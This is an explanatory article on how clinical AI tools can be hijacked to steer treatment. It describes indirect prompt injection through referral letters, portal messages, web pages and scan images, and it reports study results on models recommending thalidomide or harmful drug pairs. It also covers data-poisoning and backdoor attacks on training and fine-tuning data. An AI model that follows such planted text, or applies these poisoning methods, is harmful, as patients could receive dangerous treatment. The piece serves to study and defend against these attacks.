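# How control of a clinical AI system can become control of treatment

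## How AI advice becomes treatment, and what privilege escalation means here

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient. Older products follow fixed rules. For example, if a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose file lists a penicillin allergy, the software shows an alert. Newer products use language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. They summarise a patient's history, answer questions about which drug to give, and draft prescriptions for a doctor to approve. In a few pilot schemes, they issue the prescriptions themselves.

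Normally, only licensed professionals can prescribe. But someone who can influence the software a doctor relies on may change what the doctor prescribes, without a licence or even an account at the hospital. In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining permissions that nobody granted. How well the term fits medicine depends on what happens between a model's output and the patient's treatment.

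### From patient data to a dose

Suppose a woman comes into hospital with pneumonia and needs an antibiotic. Prescribing it starts in the electronic health record, which holds a patient's notes, results and orders, and through which clinicians order most treatment. Many people are allowed to add to the record within limits. A laboratory files her kidney results, a nurse enters her allergies, another hospital sends a letter, and she can type messages herself through the patient portal. Adding to the record does not give any of them the right to order a drug. AI tools add to it too. When one tool drafts a note from a conversation, that note becomes part of what the next tool reads.

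Software then picks out parts of the record and passes them to a model. WashU IT describes a tool from the record company Epic, used at Washington University in St. Louis, that takes in a patient's portal message and relevant parts of the record and drafts a reply. A member of the care team reviews, edits or discards the draft. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) describes another Epic assistant, which talks with the patient before a visit and helps build a list of possible topics for the physician. So text from people with no authority over treatment reaches the doctor through the model.

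The model returns a recommendation that names a drug and a dose and may give a reason. It has no authority at this point, and the doctor can ignore it as freely as a textbook. But it selects what the doctor sees. If the summary leaves out the woman's penicillin allergy, amoxicillin looks like a sensible choice, and the doctor may not check the full record.

The recommendation has no effect until it becomes an order, an instruction to treat that takes effect once an authorised person or system signs it. Software can now do much of this conversion. Microsoft says its Dragon Copilot records a consultation, picks out the clinician's spoken instructions, and lists them as suggested orders, including medications. If the hospital has enabled the link, the record system matches each suggestion to one or more real orders and lists these so that the clinician can quickly select and place one. Microsoft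 calls the suggestions memory aids, and they have no effect on their own, but by this stage software has chosen both their wording and the orders on the list.

AI advice gains authority when a clinician signs it. A training guide for clinicians, *DAX Copilot for Epic*, describes the record system as "the review and signing point" and tells them to check AI-generated content before they approve it. The clinician who signs takes responsibility for the order. But the model has supplied much of what that clinician sees, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

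A hospital pharmacist usually reviews the order next, comparing the drug and dose with the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines. The pharmacist can question the order or hold it back. This check should catch the amoxicillin if the record still lists the allergy and the pharmacist reads the record rather than the same faulty summary. It is much less likely to catch an ordinary dose of a reasonable drug that isn't the best one for this patient. It can't catch an omission, because if the doctor decides on the model's advice that no antibiotic is necessary, the pharmacist has no order to review.

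Finally, a nurse gives the drug, often after scanning barcodes on the packet and the patient's wristband. The scan only confirms that the drug matches the patient's order, so it doesn't catch an order that was wrong when the doctor signed it. The nurse can also refuse or query a dose.

### Advising, drafting and acting alone

Not every tool goes through all of these steps. The important difference is how much authority the hospital or the state has given the software. There are roughly three levels of authority.

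- The tool advises. OpenEvidence, a medical question-and-answer service for clinicians, suggests treatments, and the clinician writes any order separately.
- The tool drafts an order for signature. Epic's AI Charting suggests orders based on the conversation in the consulting room, and Healthcare Dive reports that clinicians must review them before they go through.
- The tool acts alone. Under a programme that the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) made public in January, an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for chronic conditions.

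An AI system can act alone in ways other than prescribing. An agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to read records or write orders, as well as produce text. *Prompt injection attacks* (2025), by the British GP Armitage, gives the example of an agent that processes an incoming hospital letter, arranges the appropriate tests and books the patient in with a doctor or nurse. Epic's patient chatbot, Ask Emmie, can already place someone in the queue for a video appointment, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026). Which tests a patient gets and how soon she sees a doctor can matter as much as which drug she is prescribed.

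Current use is widespread and mostly at the advisory level. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises an October 2026 JAMA study of about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. The service grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries. Yesil's *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (2026) adds that treatment and management made up 33.1% of all queries, and diagnosis 13.9%.

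Yesil also reports that the share of searches about matters outside the physician's own specialty ranged from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians. The 88% probably overstates how often emergency physicians were asking about unfamiliar subjects, because they treat patients from every other specialty. Still, a doctor who doesn't know a subject well is less likely to notice a bad answer. The researchers counted and classified queries but did not measure whether the answers were right or whether anyone followed them.

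Surveys cover a wider range of tools. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the physicians who answered the question used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Companies that sell to clinicians report heavy daily use. In a November survey by the physicians' network Doximity, more than half said they used AI every day (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*), and Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses use generative AI daily.

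Agents are less common, and the figures on their use are less reliable. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a digital security company with an obvious interest in the results. It found that 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. It also found that 72% of leaders said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. If the 72% figure is even roughly right, many hospitals could not list which of their tools advise, which draft and which act.

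### Escalation without new rights

A privilege is permission for a person or program to read, change or start something. In an ordinary case of privilege escalation, an attacker enters a hospital network through, say, a receptionist's account and exploits a flaw to gain an administrator's rights. Security staff can look for this change in the attacker's rights and reverse it by revoking the new ones.

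In the clinical form of privilege escalation, the attacker gains no new access rights. The attacker changes the information that a doctor, or a program with permission to write orders, takes into account, and the doctor or program then issues the order. Anyone who later audits the order will find a valid signature from an authorised person, made through the normal route, and no stolen rights to revoke.

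The term "privilege escalation" fits software that acts alone, because whoever controls its output controls the order. It fits less well when a tool only advises. A doctor who reads bad advice and signs the order has still made a decision, and misleading a doctor looks more like fraud than like breaking into a computer. This difference matters less as signing becomes routine.

Security researchers have a closer term for what happens to such software. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into using that authority on the outsider's behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. In the story, customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler had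 permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

Customers could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the company's billing records, even though the customer never had that permission.

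Hardy traces the problem to a compiler that "serves two masters". The company authorized it to write the statistics and the customer authorized it to write the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which authority it was using. Blocking the billing file by name would not have helped much, since the same directory held other sensitive files and more would be added. Tymshare's engineers first added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would need a token from the customer to write the customer's output, and no customer could supply one for the billing file.

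A clinical AI tool is in a similar position to the compiler. The hospital gives it permission to read records and perhaps to prepare orders, while patients, other hospitals and outside websites supply much of the text it works on. Hardy's remedy requires the program to keep one party's request separate from another's, which is hard for a language model to do.

### Instructions and data in one stream

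When a doctor asks a model about the woman with pneumonia, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the doctor's question, and extracts from the record, such as a letter from another hospital, into one long text. The software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates a likely next token from everything before it, adds that token to the end, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The calculation has no built-in boundary where a person would see the instructions stop and the letter begin, so a sentence in the letter that is phrased as an instruction can affect the output as an instruction would.

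In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in a model's input to change what the model does. An attacker with no access to the AI system can do this by writing something the system will later process, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with an older attack on databases and gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's model approves it. In a hospital, an attacker could hide the text in a referral letter or a portal message.

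Programmers largely solved the database problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never executes data as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to their instructions, or by marking outside material as data. But the model itself has no built-in separation between instructions and data, which is why he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to plan for a worst case equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use.

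By that reasoning, the same hostile text poses very different risks at the three levels of authority. If the tool only advises, a doctor sees a misleading paragraph. If it drafts orders, it produces a misleading order that still needs a signature. An agent with permission to place orders could place the misleading order itself.

Armitage cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to show how little an attacker may need. Researchers found in 2025 that a single email could make Copilot leak its user's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The flaw threatened confidentiality rather than treatment, but general practices also receive a steady flow of letters and emails from outside, and agents are starting to process them.

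### Who might want to steer treatment

The outsider is the familiar kind of attacker, usually a criminal who wants money or records, more rarely someone who wants to hurt a particular patient or discredit a hospital. Experts told Bettelheim that an outsider could use injected prompts to take over an agent working under a physician's supervision, search for sensitive information and move across clinical systems. Bettelheim adds that giving agents broad access could result in modified doctors' orders. These are warnings, not reports of attacks.

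Patients can reach the model more easily, because hospitals invite them to write to it. A patient might try to get a controlled drug, an earlier appointment or a treatment that a doctor has already refused, and might see this as self-help more than as an attack. Clinicians may not notice. TechTarget reported that when Epic released Ask Emmie, the care team had no access to transcripts of what patients typed.

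Insiders, such as employees and contractors, already have some access rights and know how the hospital works. An insider might edit a record or a tool's standing instructions to divert opioids, cover up an earlier mistake or act on a grudge.

A supplier of the model, its training data or the record system may want to favour its own products or reduce a customer's costs. It may also do harm unintentionally if someone else breaks into its systems. Fierce Healthcare reports that Epic has 43.7% of the American market for acute-care hospital records, and Epic says that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, so a single change at the company could affect very many patients. Epic is also rolling out a platform that lets hospitals build their own agents without writing code and share them with others, which will make some hospitals suppliers too.

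That leaves the commercial sponsor, usually a drug or device company that wants more prescriptions for its product. A sponsor may not have to break into anything, because it can pay the supplier, as an opioid maker once paid the health-records company Practice Fusion for alerts that encouraged opioid prescribing. OpenEvidence is free to clinicians and funded by advertising from drug and device companies, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The companies paying for the tool therefore have a stake in what doctors prescribe after using it. This is not evidence that advertisers affect its answers, and the service licenses content from leading medical journals. A sponsor would have little reason to make the tool recommend anything dangerous, because a slight preference for one of several acceptable drugs, repeated over millions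 of queries, would be worth far more. A pharmacist checking any one of the resulting orders would find nothing wrong with it.

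## Attacks through the text and images a model reads

The easiest way to influence a clinical AI tool is to get a few sentences into a letter, message, web page or scan that it will read. Since 2024, researchers have used such sentences to change models' diagnoses and drug recommendations in controlled tests. Success rates range from a few per cent to nearly 100%, partly because some models are more resistant and partly because the tests differ in what they allow the attacker to do and what they count as success.

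### How the text gets in

Anyone who controls a referral letter, another clinic's notes or the portal messages of the woman with pneumonia could add a sentence about which antibiotic she needs.

Clinicians often write a new progress note by copying from older ones, so a false statement entered in the record once may turn up weeks later in a note signed by a doctor who never checked it. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) lists copied notes among the sources an attacker could use.

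Documents from outside the record can affect many patients at once. Many tools search a collection of guidelines, papers or web pages for passages that match the question, and add what they find to the model's input. An attacker who plants text in one widely used guideline could influence every case for which a tool retrieves it. Planted instructions are already on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 11,700 pages. That is roughly one page in 100,000, across the web in general rather than on medical sites. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata, so a person checking the page would not see them.

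Images can carry text too. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that hospitals routinely receive scans from outside radiologists, sometimes on unprotected discs. They also describe how a malicious browser extension could bypass the record by altering what a clinician sends to the model.

### Orders and opinions

Planted text can give the model an order or offer an opinion about the patient. An order is plainly prompt injection, but an opinion is harder to classify. Medical records are full of assessments and recommendations that a useful model has to take into account, and a false one looks like a clinician's note rather than an instruction to the software.

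Sakib and colleagues count both orders and persuasion as prompt injection, and they compared the two. They took 591 questions from the American medical licensing exam, each describing a patient, and added a passage favouring a randomly chosen wrong answer. They tried eight kinds of passage on every question. Two kinds gave the model an order, and the other six used persuasion, such as an invented study, a fake decision-support alert, or a note reporting that specialists had agreed. The researchers counted a success only if the model answered correctly without the passage and switched to the attacker's answer with it.

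Both kinds of order succeeded at least 98% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. On the newer Qwen3.8-27B, one kind succeeded in 79.5% of cases and the other in only 4.1%. Persuasion had a lower maximum success rate but varied less overall, from 6% to 38% on Qwen and 25% to 60% on Llama, depending on the passage. In one case, a note citing expert consensus changed the recommendation for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive treatment to reassurance.

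The difference matters most for detection. When the researchers added PromptGuard 2, a program that screens text for injected instructions, it blocked every attack that used either kind of order but did not change the success rates of the six persuasive kinds.

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested persuasion alone, on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 10,932 medical questions, and its main test gives the model one false sentence supporting one wrong answer. Across 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones, mostly to the answer that the false sentence supported.

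The apparent source of the sentence made a large difference. Claims attributed to a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital procedure overturned 69.5% of correct answers, while claims presented as the patient's own belief overturned only 18.5%. But plain statements with no source overturned 65.2%, nearly as many as the official-looking ones. So the gap seems to come more from the models giving less weight to patients' beliefs than from giving extra weight to official sources. A patient who wants a particular drug would be more likely to get it with a forged letter than with a portal message.

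The content of the falsehood also mattered. Invented exceptions to a rule (64.1%) and altered thresholds (60.9%) worked far better than irrelevant details meant to distract the model (20.9%). The most effective falsehoods changed the rule for the decision, and a busy clinician may not remember every such rule either.

More reasoning before the answer didn't reliably help. It slightly lowered the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (from 39.6% to 36.1% for the latter). But the rate rose from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though both models did better on the unaltered questions. A general warning that the added context might be false cut the success rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three configurations the researchers tested.

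These figures probably overstate the failures somewhat. Clinicians and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still correct after the false sentence was added in only 84.3% of cases, so some of the switches may have been reasonable. The same panel looked at 89 answers that models gave under attack and rated 34 of them (38.2%) as wrong, influenced by the false sentence and potentially seriously harmful. However, the sample seems to lean towards successful attacks, because 75 of the 89 answers were wrong, a much higher share than in the whole benchmark. A safer reading is that when an attack worked, a bit under half of the wrong answers could have done serious harm.

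A misleading opinion can have this effect even if nobody planted it in the record. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes simulations in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash received misleading context of the kind a clinician might supply. The models repeated harmful next steps from that context, and the researchers graded the severity of those steps from mild harm to death.

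### Dangerous drugs in simulated consultations

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested conversations rather than exam questions, which have a fixed list of answers. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient talks to a model over six turns. The patient describes a complaint, then asks for treatment in turn three. The model gives its main recommendation in turn four, the patient asks whether it is safe in turn five, and the model gives follow-up advice in turn six. In the attacked version, the researchers' software added hidden text to the patient's message in turn three. The attack succeeded if the model recommended something unsafe or contraindicated in turn four.

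The mildest scenarios involved red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure, where the main danger is a delay in proper care. Others involved oxycodone, an opioid, for a cough or a headache. The most dangerous included thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea. The hidden text was tailored to the patient's details in the milder scenarios and cited invented meta-analyses and guidelines in the five most dangerous.

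The main experiment used three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each went through every scenario three times with the hidden text and three times without, for 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 (94.4%), and unsafe recommendations appeared in only 4 of the controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini failed all 36 of their attacked dialogues. Claude failed 30 of 36 and refused to recommend thalidomide all three times. (For the most dangerous scenarios, the paper reports 33 successes out of 36, but its own table lists five such scenarios, which makes 45 dialogues. The other results imply 42 of 45, so the rate is above 90% either way.)

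The bad advice often persisted after the patient asked about safety. It was still present in turn six in 75 of 108 dialogues (69.4%), including 31 of 36 for Gemini and 30 of 36 for GPT-4o-mini but only 14 of 36 for Claude. The ginseng advice persisted most often, in 41 of 45 dialogues. The opioid figure, 18 of 36, needs correcting because 10 of the 36 opioid dialogues without an attack also ended in mildly inappropriate advice. The ginseng result is more worrying in the case of the commercial sponsor discussed in the previous section, who would want to promote a plausible product rather than a notorious one.

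In October 2025 Lee and colleagues ran a small test on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario. This time, code simulating malicious software in the patient's browser added the hidden text to the first message. GPT-5 recommended thalidomide in 5 of 5 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5 of 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 4 of 5. None of the models did so in the control runs. In the one failed attack, Claude's replies included the planted content at first, but the model then corrected itself. Five runs per model are enough to show that the attack can work on a large model but too few to estimate how often, because a true success rate not much above one half could plausibly produce five successes out of five.

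The study is also limited because its dialogues followed a script, no clinician took part, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier. The browser attack assumes that the attacker already has special access. An attacker who can rewrite a patient's messages before they leave the browser could probably also rewrite the answer on the screen, without involving the model. The advantage of going through the model is that its later replies will tend to support the bad advice when the patient asks questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that text in a health record could have the same effect without any special access, but they did not test this.

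### Counting harm separately from success

An attack can influence a model's answer without endangering anyone. The model may cite a planted document, or adopt its wording, and still recommend the right treatment. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures successful attacks and clinical harm events separately. Another model rates each answer for clinical harm from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 or more counts as a successful attack, and 3 or more counts as a clinical harm event. If developers tracked only successful attacks, they might choose a defence that stops many minor failures but leaves the dangerous ones.

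The benchmark has 9,697 cases, but only 1,226 contain an attack. The other 8,471 are ordinary or borderline questions, which researchers need to check whether a defence makes a model refuse legitimate requests. In 644 of the attacks, the hostile text is part of the user's question. In the other 582, it is in a document supplied with the question, such as a false guideline update.

On Qwen-2.5-72B, 53.1% of attacks through planted documents succeeded, but only 7.8% led to a clinical harm event. When the hostile text was in the question, 77.6% succeeded and 65.7% led to a clinical harm event. Every model in the results showed more severe harm from hostile questions than from planted documents, although the researchers claim the opposite in the paper's introduction. The two kinds of attack aren't directly comparable, because the researchers built the hostile questions from exam cases and the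 planted documents around questions about research papers, which may offer fewer chances to recommend something dangerous.

Medical training did not by itself make models safer. The rate of clinical harm from planted documents was 64.1% for MMed-Llama-3-8B and 53.1% for Meditron-70B, which both have extra medical training, but below 16% for the general-purpose Qwen and Mixtral models.

Small differences in these results mean little. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 67 hostile questions and 64 planted documents, so one case changes a figure by about 1.5 points. Lee, Jang and Choi give the example of a filter that slightly raised the success rate on one model while lowering severe harm from 21.9% to 18.8%, but that drop is only two cases. The gap between 53.1% and 7.8%, or 34 cases against 5, is much more reliable.

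Sakib and colleagues later ran all 582 planted-document cases on newer models. Qwen3.8-27B gave an answer rated 2 or higher for harm in 28.9% of cases, about half the rate of the older Qwen models. A different judge rated these answers, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change of judge.

### Why a team of models does little better

Some developers have modeled AI systems on hospital case conferences, where one doctor can catch another's mistake. MDAgents rates how complex a case is and assigns it either to one model in the role of a clinician or to a team. In MedAgents, several models in the roles of specialists discuss a case until they agree. If planted text misleads one model in a team, the others might catch the error.

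Sakib and colleagues found that this protection is unreliable. On the licensing-exam questions, averaged over the eight kinds of passage, the attack succeeded against a single Qwen model in 28.7% of cases, compared with 26.8% for MDAgents and 21.7% for MedAgents, both running on Qwen. On Llama, MDAgents did worse than the single model, at 60.9% against 52.2%. On the hardest part of MedMisBench, MDAgents and the single Qwen model were almost level, at 36.1% and 36.7%.

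A vote corrects mistakes only when the voters make different ones. Suppose five doctors each get 30% of cases wrong, independently of one another. The majority will be wrong only about 16% of the time. But if all five make their mistakes on the same cases, the majority will be wrong 30% of the time, the same as one doctor alone.

Planted text makes the second situation more likely, because every member of the team reads the same altered record. Without an attack, most members of an MDAgents team running on Llama agreed on a wrong answer in about one record in five. With the planted passage, they did so in almost two thirds of records, and the answer was nearly always the one the attacker wanted. The members also shared the weaknesses of the one model they all ran on. A team of different models might do better, though its members would still read the same record.

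The researchers took records in which a model had followed the planted passage and asked the same model to judge that passage separately, against the patient's findings alone. It rejected the passage as unsupported in 84% to 89% of them, so a lack of medical knowledge does not explain the failure. The researchers' proposed defence relies on this separate check.

Attackers succeed even more often when they can try again. In a test of 100 cases on Qwen, another model rewrote the planted text up to five times after seeing each answer. Passages that appealed to logic had worked on about 38% of the full set of questions. With rewriting, they succeeded in 54% of the test cases against the single model and 64% against MDAgents. The attacker has to see the answers to do this. A patient using a chatbot can, but someone who plants a sentence in a referral letter usually gets one attempt and never learns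 the result.

### Text inside images

Models that interpret images can also read any writing in them. Clusmann and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to describe images of 18 cancers that doctors had confirmed under the microscope. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy images and photographs of skin. In 594 attacks, the researchers added an instruction to report a healthy organ. They placed it in the typed request, in the image itself or in the preceding image. Some versions used tiny or faint lettering that a person would be unlikely to notice.

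| Model | Cancers missed without planted text | Cancers missed with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models read scans poorly even without an attack, and no hospital should have relied on them for this. Tiny and faint lettering worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, though faint lettering was much less effective on the Claude models. A second copy of the model, told to check the same altered image for malicious content, mostly failed to help.

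Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, extended the method to video. They tested four models on 100 clips of operations and endoscopies, with eight tasks such as finding a polyp or a sponge left in the patient. In their scenario, the attacker has access to the connection between the camera and the model, which is much harder than getting something into a pile of referrals. With false text on screen for the whole clip, average accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of the four. It fell from 65% to 24% for GPT-o4-mini-high and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less, though GPT-o4-mini-high still fell to about 40%.

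False text could make a model miss bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. On ten clips with no bleeding, false text cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. An overlay styled as ordinary device information misled GPT-o4-mini-high as often as an obvious one did, but it was less effective on the other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses sometimes included a warning that the on-screen text did not match the video.

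### How realistic the tests are

In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of how well medical language models cope with difficult or misleading input. They judged that 11 used scenarios that could plausibly occur in practice, 19 did not, and three had mixed results. The 19 included the study by Clusmann and colleagues and an earlier version of the thalidomide study.

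This result follows largely from the reviewers' definition of plausibility. They asked whether a clinician might plausibly put the question to a model in routine work, and they counted any intent to deceive as implausible, so no test of a deliberate attack could pass. That rule accounts for 15 of the 19 failures. The review is good evidence that researchers know too little about how models handle ordinary gaps and errors in the record, but it provides little evidence about what an attacker could do. One of its other criticisms does apply to attacks: nearly all the studies tested a model's response to single, isolated prompts, whereas doctors revise a diagnosis over days as new results arrive.

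A bigger weakness of the attack tests is that they give the hostile text directly to the model. Lee, Jang and Choi guarantee that the model sees the planted document in every case, and Sakib and colleagues leave open how the text would enter the record. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) makes the general objection that such tests show what happens after a system retrieves a planted document, but not that it would retrieve the document in response to a natural question. To estimate the risk to a patient, one would therefore have to multiply the success rates by the chance that the text reaches the model, which is unknown for hospital systems. That chance is probably high for a referral letter that the software summarises in full, and much lower for one web page among millions.

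Real records also contain evidence for the right answer. Zhou and colleagues ran a second version of their test in which they gave the models a true statement supporting the correct answer and a false one supporting each wrong answer. Average accuracy barely changed, at 70.5%, and the models abandoned 18.7% of their correct answers instead of 51.5%. This version may be closer to hospital conditions, although few records state the correct answer so plainly.

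The tests probably understate the danger in other ways too. Sakib and colleagues picked the attacker's answer at random, so it was often implausible, whereas a real attacker would choose a wrong answer that a doctor might accept. None of the tests with written text used a complete hospital record, which can run to hundreds of pages. A planted sentence might get lost in so much text, or software that searches the record for passages relevant to the doctor's question might select it because it was written to answer that question.

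## Attacks that change the model itself

An attacker who alters a model in advance doesn't need to put anything in a patient's record. The tool could recommend the wrong antibiotic for the woman with pneumonia even if her record were accurate, and it could do the same for every other patient whose doctor asks it a similar question.

A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. In pretraining, a developer adjusts them using a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer, or a company or hospital that wants a specialised version, adjusts them again using a much smaller set of example answers. The finished weights are stored in a file that people can copy, edit and replace. Whoever runs the tool then writes its standing instructions. Different people have access at each stage.

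### Poisoned training text

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model later gives wrong outputs. Almost anyone can attempt this at the pretraining stage by publishing false articles online and waiting for a developer's software to collect them. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system, notes that an attacker can put such articles in invisible parts of a web page. One successful attack could affect the patients of every clinician who uses any product built on the model.

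Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this without publishing anything online. They replaced some of The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use for training, with false medical articles written by an AI. They then trained models on the altered text and compared them with models trained on the original.

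In one test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. They used 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to the researchers, whom Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*.

A rise of 4.8% is modest, and the headline of Tangermann's article, which says that the whole model "becomes compromised", is too strong. Carew, who summarised the study for other physicians, gives its p-value as 0.038. If the poisoning had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about one in 26 experiments. Carew also notes that the researchers used only one training dataset. The study is better evidence that very small amounts of false text can do harm than it is of how much harm they do.

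The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. An attack can have little effect on a benchmark score because the benchmark covers all of medicine, while the attacker may care about only one drug. If three questions in a 1,000-question exam concern the attacker's target, a model that gets all three wrong loses 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the random variation in a score from an exam of that length.

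Alber and colleagues also tested a way to catch the harmful answers by comparing the models' output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that percentage with the percentage of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%, implying that about one alarm in five was false.

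The check has two limits. It can't detect a model favouring a sponsor's drug over an equally acceptable one, because the model has stated no false relationship for the graph to contradict. It also depends on the graph being accurate, and researchers build such graphs from published papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could corrupt the graphs with text written by a language model.

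### How many documents an attacker needs

Current models learn from far more than 100 billion tokens. TechSpot quotes an estimate by Alber and colleagues that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They multiplied both the amount of training text and the number of articles by 20, which assumes that the attacker needs to supply a fixed share of the data.

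Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this assumption can be wrong. They studied backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in the input. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

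This finding probably doesn't carry over to the vaccine attack. Clean training text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents. But true claims about vaccines counteract false ones, and a larger dataset contains more true claims. As models grow, an attacker may therefore need more articles to mislead every user, but may not need more to plant a hidden trigger.

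Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that developers use after pretraining to make models helpful and safe. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

### Poisoned fine-tuning

Fewer people can reach the fine-tuning data. They include the supplier's staff, contractors who write or rate example answers, and hospital employees whose corrections the supplier uses for training. An attack here also puts fewer patients at risk, because it changes only the specialised version, which may serve one hospital or all of the supplier's customers. But fine-tuning uses far less data, so each bad example has more influence.

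In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 1,200 discharge notes from a public database of intensive-care patients to ask models whether each patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. They prepared a normal answer and a harmful one for each question. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (a pair that can cause serious bleeding), or ordered many unnecessary scans. They fine-tuned models on answers for 1,000 patients and tested them on the other 200. In a separate attack, they added hostile text to the standing instructions without changing the weights.

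The table gives the share of test patients for whom GPT-4o made each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Unaltered model | Hostile standing instructions | Fine-tuned on normal answers | Fine-tuned on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug pair | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 43.3% | 93.5% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
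| X-ray | 60.2% | 89.6% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

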